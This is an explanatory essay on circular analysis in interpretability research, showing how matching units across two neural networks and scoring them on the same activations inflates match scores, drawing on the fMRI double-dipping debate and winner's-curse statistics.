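# Circular analysis when units are matched and scored on the same activations

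## How are units matched across two networks, and where do the data enter twice?

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made of many small components. The number a component outputs for a given input is its activation. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often study these components one at a time. They have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves, and neurons in language models that respond when the previous token (a word or a piece of one) contains a comma. The term unit covers any one such measured component: a neuron, a channel (a filter that an image network applies at every position of the picture), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

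Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights, and the seventeenth unit of a layer in one has no reason to correspond to the seventeenth unit in the other. The networks may still have learned the same features in a different order. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes a broad version of this idea, called universality, in which analogous features, and analogous circuits of connected features, form across models and tasks. The paper labels the claim speculative. If it holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

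Later writers distinguish two forms of the claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines weak universality as networks converging on the same algorithms, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality means that the internal representations themselves converge. The evidence for the strong form is thinner and comes mostly from measures of representational similarity that recent studies have found to be fragile.

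One way to test the strong form at the level of single units is to pair each unit in one network with the unit in the other that behaves most like it, then report how alike the pairs are. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Circular analysis raises the prior question of whether the correlation is really as high as the researcher reports.

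### From activations to a correlation matrix

To match units across two networks, a researcher runs the same inputs through both and records every unit's activations. The first network's activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per observation and one column per unit. The second network's activations form a matrix $Y$ with the same rows but a column for each of its own units. The rows are usually tokens in a language model, while in an image network they are images or positions within images.

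Two units behave alike if their columns rise and fall together, and the usual measure of this is the Pearson correlation. For unit $i$ of the first network and unit $j$ of the second, over $T$ observations,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)(y_{tj}-\bar{y}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_{tj}-\bar{y}_j)^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the two column means. Suppose that on four tokens one unit has activations 0, 0, 3, 1 and another has 0, 1, 2, 1. Both means are 1. The deviations are −1, −1, 2, 0 and −1, 0, 1, 0, their products add up to 3, and the denominator is $\sqrt{6}\times\sqrt{2}\approx 3.46$, so the correlation is about 0.87. Doubling every activation of either unit would leave it unchanged, which is useful because networks scale their activations differently.

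*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) centres every column on its mean and rescales it to unit length. The correlation between two units is then the product $x_i^\top y_j$ of their columns, and the matrix product $X^\top Y$ contains all the correlations, with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second. Each row lists one unit's similarity to its candidates, the units in the second network it could be matched to.

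For sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can match features by their decoder weights instead of by correlating their activations. A feature's decoder weights give the direction it writes back into the network. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that the two comparisons can disagree completely: two features may have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or orthogonal directions and identical activation patterns. (Their activation measure is closely related to the Pearson correlation but skips the centring.) The choice matters for circular analysis because decoder weights are fixed after training and can be read exactly, whereas a correlation between activations is an estimate that depends on which tokens or images the researcher ran.

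### Three rules on one small matrix

A correlation matrix does not yet pair anything. Take two networks of three units each, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, with these correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A3** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The best match of a unit is the candidate with the highest correlation in its row. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, A3 is matched to B2, and B3 is left unmatched. Graph theorists call this kind of assignment, in which units can share a partner, a semi-matching.

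One-to-one matching uses each unit at most once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. With three units in each network, there are six complete pairings. The best one leaves out the largest correlation in the table, A1–B1. It matches A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9, while pairings that include A1–B1 total at most 1.5.

Mutual nearest neighbours are two units that are each other's best match. A1 and B1 are the only such pair here, because each correlates most highly with the other. A2's best match is B1, but B1's is A1. A3's best match is B2, but B2's is also A1.

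The correlation between the two units in a matched pair is the pair's match score. Researchers usually report either the average score or the match rate, which is the share of units whose match meets a stated criterion, such as a correlation above 0.5.

| Rule | Pairs | Average score | Match rate above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.63 | 2 of 3 |
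| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1 | 0.90 | 1 of 3 |

The strictest rule gives the highest average and the lowest match rate because it keeps only one pair and averages over that pair alone. The result of best matching also depends on which network you start from. Starting from the second network, B1 and B2 both match best with A1, and B3 matches best with A3, so the average is 0.67 instead of 0.70.

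All three rules are in use, with variations. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), a comparison of sparse-autoencoder features across language models, pairs features by Pearson correlation, both many-to-one and one-to-one. Its one-to-one procedure is greedy, repeatedly taking the highest correlation among the units still free. On the small matrix, greedy pairing would take A1–B1, then A3–B2, and leave A2 with B3 at 0.2, for a total of 1.5 against the optimal 1.9. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a search for shared units across eight image models, relaxes the mutual rule so that two units match if each is among the other's five nearest. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report one-way, mutual and greedy match rates on decoder weights and prefer the mutual rate as the most conservative. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random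 starts, only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features had a mutual partner at a threshold of 0.7.

The best-match average can never fall below the one-to-one average on the same table, because the highest entry in a row is at least as large as any other entry in it. *SharedSAE* (2026) therefore uses unconstrained best matches between separately trained autoencoders as an upper bound on what any one-to-one assignment could achieve. But best matching tends to make a wide network look similar to every other network, as Khosla and Williams show with a noiseless example. Two networks of three units have a best-match score of zero with each other, yet both score a perfect 1 against a third network of six units that contains a counterpart for every unit of either. Their remedy, soft matching, lets a unit divide its weight among several partners but requires every unit in the wider network to receive a fixed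 total weight. In the example, this lowers the perfect scores to 0.5.

The threshold is also a convention. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared neurons across five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers acknowledged that no principled threshold separates universal neurons from the rest, and required a neuron's best correlation to exceed a baseline from randomly rotated activations by 0.5. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed.

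### Where the data enter twice

Everything so far has treated the correlation matrix as known. In practice a researcher has a finite sample of text or images and computes the matrix from that. The quantity of interest is the true correlation, the one two units would have over unlimited text (or images) from the same source. Each entry in the computed table equals the true correlation plus an error that depends on the sample:

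$$r_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

For a pair of units chosen in advance, the error $e_{ij}$ does little harm because it roughly cancels on average. The error no longer cancels when matching selects the largest $r_{ij}$ in a row, since an entry can be the largest because either its $\rho_{ij}$ or its $e_{ij}$ is high.

Suppose the third row of the small matrix came from a modest sample, and A3's true correlation with each of the three candidates is 0.3. If the sampling errors were −0.1, +0.1 and 0, the best-match rule selects B2 and the researcher reports a score of 0.4. On a fresh sample, A3 and B2 would correlate at about 0.3 on average. Each calculation was correct, but the reported score is too high because the researcher used the same activations to choose B2 and to measure how well it matches A3. A score obtained this way is an in-sample score. Neuroscientists encountered the same problem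 in brain imaging and call the practice double dipping or circular analysis.

The other two rules also favour matches whose correlations are overestimated by chance. One-to-one matching selects the whole pairing with the highest total, so it favours pairings whose errors happen to raise that total. The mutual rule requires an entry to be the largest in both its row and its column, so it selects more strictly for both a high true correlation and a favourable error. Match rates are inflated whenever an error lifts a unit's best score over the threshold. The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and the amount of independent data behind each correlation, and it can be negligible. If A1 truly correlates at 0.9 with one candidate and at 0.1 with all others, almost any sample will select the right partner, and selection adds hardly any bias.

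The usual notation makes the double use easy to overlook. Papers tend to define the correlation with an expectation, $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]$, as if it were a property of the two units, and then compute it as an average over one dataset. Suvorikova and colleagues explicitly treat their similarities between features as estimates from a finite sample of documents, with errors that they have to carry through to the final comparison.

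### The prototype: *Convergent Learning*

The design goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which examined whether networks that perform equally well learn the same features. The researchers trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from four random initialisations. All four followed AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. They ranked the correct category first for between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of validation images.

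They ran the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set through the networks and computed each unit's mean and standard deviation, as well as its correlation with every unit in the same layer of another network. In convolutional layers, they computed these statistics over positions in the image as well as over images. They then used the correlation matrix for the first two networks to find both a semi-matching and a one-to-one matching.

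For many units, especially the highly correlated ones, the two rules picked the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same subject: if one has six filters for faces and the other five, the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated partner. The correlations of best matches in conv1 ran from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and deeper layers did worse:

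| Layer | Candidates per unit | Positions per image | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 75% |

The match rate was 83 per cent in the first layer and 8 per cent in the fourth. Repeating the matching with mutual information, which also registers non-linear dependence, left seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 unchanged. A further test used a sparse linear model to predict units without a single partner from a few units in the other network. The model needed an average of 4.7 units per prediction in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. Its predictions were poor in deeper layers, for reasons the researchers said they did not fully understand. They concluded that networks share a core of features, that some rarer features appear in one network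 but not another, and that groups of units often span the same small subspace even where individual units differ.

Li and colleagues used the same validation images to compute the correlation matrix, choose each unit's partner, and obtain the correlations that they plotted and counted against the 0.5 mark. These images were held out from training the networks but not from the matching. The picture patches they used to illustrate matched pairs also came from the validation set.

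Any bias from matching and scoring units on the same activations would tend to overstate the shared core and understate the percentages in the last column, so it threatens the finding that many units lack a partner less than the finding of a shared core. The sample was also large for 2015, which should limit the bias. Each conv1 channel has 3,025 positions per image, or about 151 million activations over the whole set, for a choice among only 96 candidates, although neighbouring positions in a photograph are far from independent. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, each neuron has 98,304 candidates in each of the other models, and 100 million tokens to choose among them.

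## What did neuroimaging learn about double dipping, and does the lesson carry over?

By 2009, brain imaging researchers commonly selected from tens of thousands of noisy candidates and scored the winners on the same measurements. That year, two groups of critics explained what was wrong with this practice, and the dispute that followed clarified several points that are also relevant to matching units.

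Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, on the order of 100,000, and records a new image every two or three seconds. A session consists of several runs, each a stretch of continuous scanning. Researchers cannot discuss every voxel individually, so they choose a region of interest, often the voxels that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to another, and analyse its average response. The analysis is circular if they use the same scans both to choose the region and to compute its average.

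Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42 per cent) had at least one analysis that selected data and then used the same data to measure something related to the selection. Another 20 (14 per cent) did not describe their methods in enough detail to judge. The team did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper counted if it had even one such analysis, its main claim might rest on other evidence, and the survey could not measure how large the distortions were.

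### Random numbers that pass for findings

To show that the distortions can be large, Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran accepted analyses on data whose true answer they knew. In one, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell which category a person was viewing and which judgement they were making from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They first pooled all the runs and kept every voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then split the data, using odd runs for training and even runs for testing. The classifier gave each test pattern the label of the training pattern it correlated with more strongly, so chance accuracy was 50%.

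The decoder identified both the category and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Randomly generated numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results. When the researchers selected the voxels using data independent of the test set, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, which showed that the original result was an artefact. Category decoding dropped to about 75 per cent but remained significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

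The odd–even split failed because it came after voxel selection, which had already favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree between odd and even runs. A researcher who matches units on a whole corpus and then confirms the matches on each half of it makes the same mistake.

A simpler simulation is even closer to unit matching. Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 simulated response channels random values in seven conditions and compared each channel with seven smooth tuning curves, each peaking at a different condition. They assigned each channel to the curve it fitted best, which is best matching with seven candidates, and averaged the channels within each group. The averages showed strong and highly significant tuning, although the data contained none.

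Careful statistics at the selection stage did not prevent this problem in a simulation. The team simulated a brain of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels over 200 time points, with a block of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the block with the contrast A − D, the response to A minus the response to D, and corrected strictly for the number of voxels. The analysis found the right place, but at the edges of the block, noise caused it to miss some active voxels and include some inactive ones. Voxels whose noise raised their response to A were more likely to be selected.

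The researchers then compared A with B in the selected region, using the same data. The true difference was zero, so a test at the 0.05 level should give about 5 false positives in 100 simulated experiments, but it gave 20. At the 0.01 level it gave 9 instead of about 1. A valid test for whether a region exists therefore does not guarantee that measurements taken inside it are valid.

### The independence rule

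Kriegeskorte and colleagues concluded from these cases that reusing data distorts estimates and invalidates tests whenever the result statistic is not inherently independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect in question does not exist. This rule still allows data to be used twice when the two statistics are independent. They are independent if, over many repetitions of the experiment with no real effect, a voxel's selection result would carry no information about its final test result. Selecting the amygdala by its anatomy satisfies the rule, but selecting voxels by A − D and then testing A − B violates it, because the noise in A enters both.

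Many researchers tried to satisfy the rule with orthogonal contrasts. They might select voxels that respond strongly overall, by A + B, and test the difference A − B. The weights of the two contrasts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the products of matching weights add up to zero, which is what orthogonal means. But this is a fact about the weights, while independence also depends on how precisely the experiment measured each condition. Suppose a researcher estimates a voxel's response to A from $n_A$ measurements and its response to B from $n_B$, all with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the two contrasts is then

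$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a+\hat b,\;\hat a-\hat b)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)-\operatorname{Var}(\hat b)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A}-\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

With 100 measurements of each condition, the covariance is zero and the selection does not bias the comparison. With 150 of A and 50 of B, the covariance is about $-0.013\,\sigma^2$. The estimate for B is noisier, so a high sum is more often due to positive noise in B than in A, and the selected voxels show a false preference for B.

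For any design analysed by ordinary least squares, the condition for avoiding selection bias is $c_{\text{sel}}^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} c_{\text{test}} = 0$, where $c_{\text{sel}}$ and $c_{\text{test}}$ hold the weights of the selection and test contrasts and $X$ describes which experimental condition applied at each measurement. Noise that persists from one image to the next adds a further term and can introduce bias even when the formula gives zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked this on 200,000 time courses of pure noise, keeping the 1 per cent with the highest A + B. A − B was unbiased in the balanced design with independent noise, but biased in an unbalanced design and in one with strongly dependent noise.

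Matching units by correlation and then reporting those correlations directly violates the rule, because the same number is used to choose the pairs and to score them. Matching units by their fixed decoder weights and scoring the pairs by correlation satisfies the rule, provided the researcher computes the correlations on text that was not used to train the autoencoders.

### A policy for selective analysis

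Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned the rule into a sequence of decisions. A researcher should first ask whether the study needs a selection at all, since it is often possible to map the whole brain and report every location with a correction for the number of tests. If the study does need one, the researcher should check whether every reported statistic is independent of the selection criterion. If the researcher can demonstrate independence, they should use all the data for both selection and testing, because splitting would only reduce statistical power. Otherwise, they should use one part of the data for selection and another for the result. Cross-validation, which rotates the parts, recovers much of the lost power as long as the selection is repeated in every fold.

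For studies with too little data to split, the policy offered two alternatives. Researchers could model the effect of the selection and correct for it, though the methods for this did not yet exist, or they could report the biased numbers with a visible mark on each one. The team regarded the second option as a last resort.

Splitting the data only works if the two parts have independent noise. Noise in fMRI carries over from one image to the next, so putting odd-numbered images in one set and even-numbered images in the other leaves much the same noise in both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommended dividing the data by whole runs. They did not ask for different volunteers in the two sets. If the claim is about a particular group of people, the same people can appear in both sets as long as the noise is independent.

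They also noted that the distortion grows with the number of channels to choose from and the noise in each, and shrinks when the selection is constrained, for instance by requiring the voxels to form one connected block. They advised researchers who suspect a problem to run the whole analysis, including the selection, on random data. A spurious effect there reveals circularity, but a clean result does not rule it out.

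### The quarrel over "voodoo correlations"

Kriegeskorte and colleagues had no estimate of how far the published numbers were off. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) started from those numbers in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. An earlier version was titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", which is still used as a nickname for the article. They collected 55 articles that reported 274 significant correlations between people's brain activity and their scores on some measure of personality or emotion. Some of the correlations were startlingly high. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and another reported 0.96 between anxiety-proneness and the response to angry speech.

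Values like these should be out of reach, because noise in either measure weakens any correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

A measure's reliability is how consistent its results are when it is repeated. Vul and colleagues put it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for single voxels. Even a perfect underlying relationship would then produce an observed correlation of only $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.75 (the article gives 0.74). Many of the published correlations were higher.

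The critics asked the researchers how they had calculated their correlations and received details for 53 of the 55 articles. In 28 of these (53 per cent), the researchers had correlated every voxel's activity with the personality score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation for those voxels in the same people. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 articles.

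Vul and colleagues then simulated the procedure on pure noise, running 1,000 experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels each. Keeping only voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01 produced very high correlations and a convincing scatterplot. With 10 subjects, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to pass that threshold, so the procedure could hardly have produced a low one.

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" illustrates circular analysis with an example from outside neuroscience. It reports a set of New York stocks whose prices had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days. The set came from checking 3,315 stocks and averaging only the correlations that passed a high threshold, so nobody should expect the relationship to last beyond those ten days.

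Selection can also create a spurious difference between two groups. Vul and colleagues analyzed a 2006 study of jealousy by Takahashi and colleagues, in which activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. Takahashi and colleagues had located the region by searching for the correlation in men, so selection inflated only the men's figure. Comparing best-matched units with randomly chosen pairs has the same flaw, because only the matched pairs come from a search.

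### Which objections hold up

The critics called on authors to reanalyse their data, and several neuroimaging researchers objected. The most important reply, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009), accepted that the reported correlations were too high, though perhaps by less than Vul and colleagues feared, but rejected the description of the method. It argued that a whole-brain regression is a valid single step that identifies where reliable correlations exist. The correlation reported beside the scatterplot describes a region that the regression has already found, and the survey had asked only about that later step.

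In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) similarly thought that Vul et al.'s article cast unjustified suspicion on confirmatory methods at the foundation of neuroimaging. They thought it essentially made two familiar points, that researchers must account for multiple testing and that papers often describe their methods poorly.

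This defence is partly correct. If a study properly controls the chance of a false alarm across all voxels, its claim that some region correlates with anxiety may stand even if the coefficient is inflated. Vul and colleagues accepted this in principle but questioned whether all the studies had made the correction properly. Their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* separated the two problems, as Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back* reported at the time. They considered non-independence common but probably less serious than the other problem, which they called the Forman error. That error almost invalidated a study's conclusions, but they knew of only two papers that had made it.

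Correcting for multiple tests still leaves the size of the correlation inflated. It raises the threshold for selecting voxels, and voxels that pass a higher threshold are more likely to have been boosted by noise. Whether this distortion matters therefore depends on whether a study claims that a relationship exists or that it is strong. Vul and colleagues pointed out that few readers would interpret a t value of 13.2 as a measure of effect size, while essentially everyone interprets a correlation that way.

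Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples. He imagined a study of 20 people with ten regions defined in advance by anatomy, where the true correlation is 0.4. At a threshold of p < 0.005, each region has a 13 per cent chance of reaching significance. To reach it, a region's observed correlation must be at least 0.6, and in 10,000 simulated tests the significant correlations averaged 0.69. He also noted that a real study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 for one effect, while a follow-up with 53 people found −0.28.

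Yarkoni presented this as a different cause, but it works by the same mechanism one step later. A significance threshold applied to the results selects overestimates even when an independent criterion chose the regions. Likewise, a researcher who matches units on one set of tokens and scores them on another reintroduces part of the bias by averaging only the held-out scores above 0.5.

### From voxels to units

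One of the published comments, *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), classed the whole problem as a type of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. On that view the lesson ought to carry over wherever a study has the same structure, and for unit matching the parts line up closely:

| Brain imaging | Unit matching |
|---|---|
| Voxel | Candidate in the second network |
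| Stimulus contrast or personality score | Activations of the unit that needs a partner |
| Selected region | Matched pair |
| Response or correlation of the region | Match score |
| Scan run | Document |
| Person in the scanner | Pair of networks |

The last two rows follow the designs that Kriegeskorte and colleagues discussed. Tokens in one document share a topic and a style, much as successive images share noise, so it is natural to keep each document whole when splitting the data. The same two networks can appear on both sides of the split, for the same reason that volunteers can. In the personality studies, the observations are people, so a person corresponds to a token.

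Unit matching differs most from neuroimaging in the amount of data. When two variables are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of $n$ independent observations still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For ten people that is 0.33, large enough for a search through 10,000 voxels to find strong correlations by chance. For 100 million independent tokens it would be 0.0001. Tokens are far from independent, so $n$ should be the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Even if that were only 100,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.003. Inflation on the scale of the "voodoo" correlations is therefore unlikely for units that are active across a large corpus, though a unit that fires on only a handful of tokens may be closer to the ten-person case.

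Scanner time is expensive, and a neuroimaging study that sets aside half its runs may lose the power to detect anything. Researchers comparing two language models usually don't have this excuse for reusing data, because they can run another batch of text through both.

In other respects, matching is more exposed to circularity than neuroimaging is. A brain study typically selects a few regions, whereas a matching study makes one selection for every unit, or 98,304 for each pair of models in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues. Averaging over so many scores makes the result look precise, but it doesn't remove the bias, which has the same sign in nearly all of them. Units in a language model also don't have neighbours in the way voxels do, so the search isn't limited by a requirement that the selected units form a connected region.

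Networks also lack the warning sign that started the dispute in neuroimaging. Vul and colleagues became suspicious because the reported correlations were higher than noisy instruments could produce. A network returns the same activations each time it reads the same text, so its reliability is essentially perfect and does not cap correlations at 0.75. Two units may really correlate at 0.95, so a reader cannot tell an inflated score from an unbiased one by its size.

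The best defence of the brain studies also helps matching studies less. After a simple correction for the number of tests, showing that a unit has some counterpart among 98,304 candidates would require a correlation about five standard errors above zero, or 0.016 with an effective sample of 100,000. Nearly every unit in two networks trained on the same text would have a candidate above that threshold, and nobody would take it as evidence of a shared feature. Claims about universality depend on how strong the matches are, and selection inflates that strength.

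### The dead salmon and what it leaves out

Interpretability researchers have borrowed from this episode in neuroimaging, though mostly from a different part of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a scanner photographs of people in social situations and found voxels that seemed to respond. They had tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with an untrained, randomly initialised version of BERT, an early language model. When the paper tests the model's activations on 300 film reviews without correction, some correlate significantly with whether the review is positive.

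As a remedy, it proposes running the same method on many randomised copies of the network and counting how often they score as well as the trained one. With $B$ copies, the p-value is one plus the number of copies that match or beat the real score, divided by $B+1$. This is a demanding test. Simple classifiers trained on each layer of the real BERT detected sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer passed the test against 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

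For matching, such a test would match and score randomised networks in exactly the same way as the trained ones. Selection then inflates both sets of scores, so the test can fairly show that trained networks resemble each other more than random ones do. It does not show what the trained pair's match score would be without the inflation, because the amount of inflation depends on how the true correlations are spread across the candidates, and random networks will generally have a different spread.

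*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not address circular analysis beyond citing Vul and colleagues once, in a list of neuroimaging's problems, for non-independent analyses that produce spuriously large correlations. It does not cite Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Its main subject is the problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which more data would not fix. Circular selection would belong under estimation error, one of the four kinds of failure the paper distinguishes, alongside missing corrections for multiple tests. Those corrections would have removed the false activity found in the dead salmon, but they would not lower a match score inflated by circular selection.

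## Why does choosing the best match inflate its score, and by how much?

The inflation depends on the number of candidates, the amount of independent data, and how far the best candidate's true correlation exceeds the others'. All three effects follow from writing a measured correlation as a true value plus an error, $r = \rho + e$.

### The error in a single correlation

Suppose a researcher fixes a pair of units in advance and measures their correlation on many separate samples, each with $n$ independent observations. The results scatter around the true correlation $\rho$. Their standard deviation, called the standard error, is about

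$$\mathrm{SE}(r)\approx\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) derives this classical result as a special case of a more general formula. With 400 observations, the standard error is 0.05 for unrelated units, about 0.04 at a true correlation of 0.45, and just under 0.01 at 0.9. Halving any of these takes four times as much data. The classical formula assumes roughly normal activations, which poorly describes units that seldom fire. The sample correlation is also biased slightly towards zero, but at 400 observations the bias is negligible, at less than 0.001.

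### Why the chosen pair scores too high

Now let the data choose the partner. Take one unit in the first network, with true correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_N$ to its $N$ candidates. Let $j^*$ be the candidate with the highest true correlation and $\hat\jmath$ the candidate with the highest measured one. The in-sample score is $r_{\hat\jmath}$. The held-out score, $r'_{\hat\jmath}$, is the correlation of the same pair on activations that played no part in the choice. On average over many samples,

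$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\hat\jmath}]\;\ge\;\rho_{j^*}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\rho_{\hat\jmath}]=\mathbb{E}[r'_{\hat\jmath}]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\hat\jmath$ has the highest measured correlation in every sample, so $r_{\hat\jmath}$ is at least as large as $r_{j^*}$. The candidate $j^*$ does not depend on the sample, so its errors average to zero and the mean of $r_{j^*}$ is $\rho_{j^*}$. The right-hand inequality holds because no candidate, including $\hat\jmath$, has a higher true correlation than $j^*$. The errors in the fresh activations are unrelated to the choice of $\hat\jmath$, so the held-out score equals the chosen pair's true correlation on average.

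*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves both inequalities in a more general form, for any set of noisy estimates from which someone takes the largest. The in-sample score is unbiased only if the truly best candidate always scores highest. The held-out score falls short of the best candidate's true value whenever an inferior candidate has some chance of being selected. The derivation doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent. Independence affects only the size of the inflation.

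Optimism, the in-sample score minus the held-out score, therefore has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\hat\jmath}-r'_{\hat\jmath}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_{\hat\jmath}]-\rho_{j^*}}_{\text{overstating the best}}+\underbrace{\rho_{j^*}-\mathbb{E}[\rho_{\hat\jmath}]}_{\text{picking the wrong one}}$$

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same identity for experiments in which a firm randomly assigns people to several versions of something and adopts the version with the best average. It calls the second part regret, the usual term in decision theory, and argues that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

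The same choice arises in matching. If a study claims that the pairs it lists are similar, the quantity of interest is $\rho_{\hat\jmath}$, and the held-out score estimates it without bias. If it claims that a unit has a counterpart somewhere in the other network, the quantity of interest is $\rho_{j^*}$, and the in-sample score is too high and the held-out score too low. Van Hasselt notes earlier proofs that no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased in general, even for two normal variables.

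The argument also requires errors that average zero. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined what happens when they do not. They simulated a setting in which no policy for assigning refugees to cities could improve expected employment over random assignment. A standard method that used a predictive model to both choose and evaluate the assignments still reported gains of around 60 per cent. They also proved that fitting separate models to separate halves of the data does not remove such false gains if the models have systematic errors. A sample correlation is an almost unbiased estimate of the true correlation, provided that the held-out text comes from the source the claim is about.

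### Example 1: no true partner

Suppose a unit has no counterpart, so its true correlation with every candidate is zero. With 1,000 independent observations, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.032. Suppose also that there are 36,864 candidates, the number of neurons in the smallest GPT-2 model. The largest of 36,864 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 4.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best correlation is $4.16\times0.032\approx0.13$. On fresh data, the chosen pair's correlation averages zero. With a million independent observations, the standard error is 0.001 and the expected best correlation is about 0.004.

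The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives the following expected best scores for a unit with no partner:

| Candidates | Highest draw, in standard errors | 1,000 observations | 100,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 36,864 | 4.16 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 98,304 | 4.38 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

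The amount of data matters far more than the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 98,304 multiplies the inflation by 2.3, while using 100 times as much data divides it by 10. Ranking candidates by the absolute value of the correlation in effect doubles their number, which raises the inflation from 0.13 to 0.14.

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent and roughly normal. For independent normal variables, the squared sample correlation exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$ (*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models*, 2017). With a fixed sample size, the largest correlation can come close to 1 if the number of candidates grows without limit. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) gives an extension in which only the candidates have to be normal and independent,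 and the variable being matched can have any distribution.

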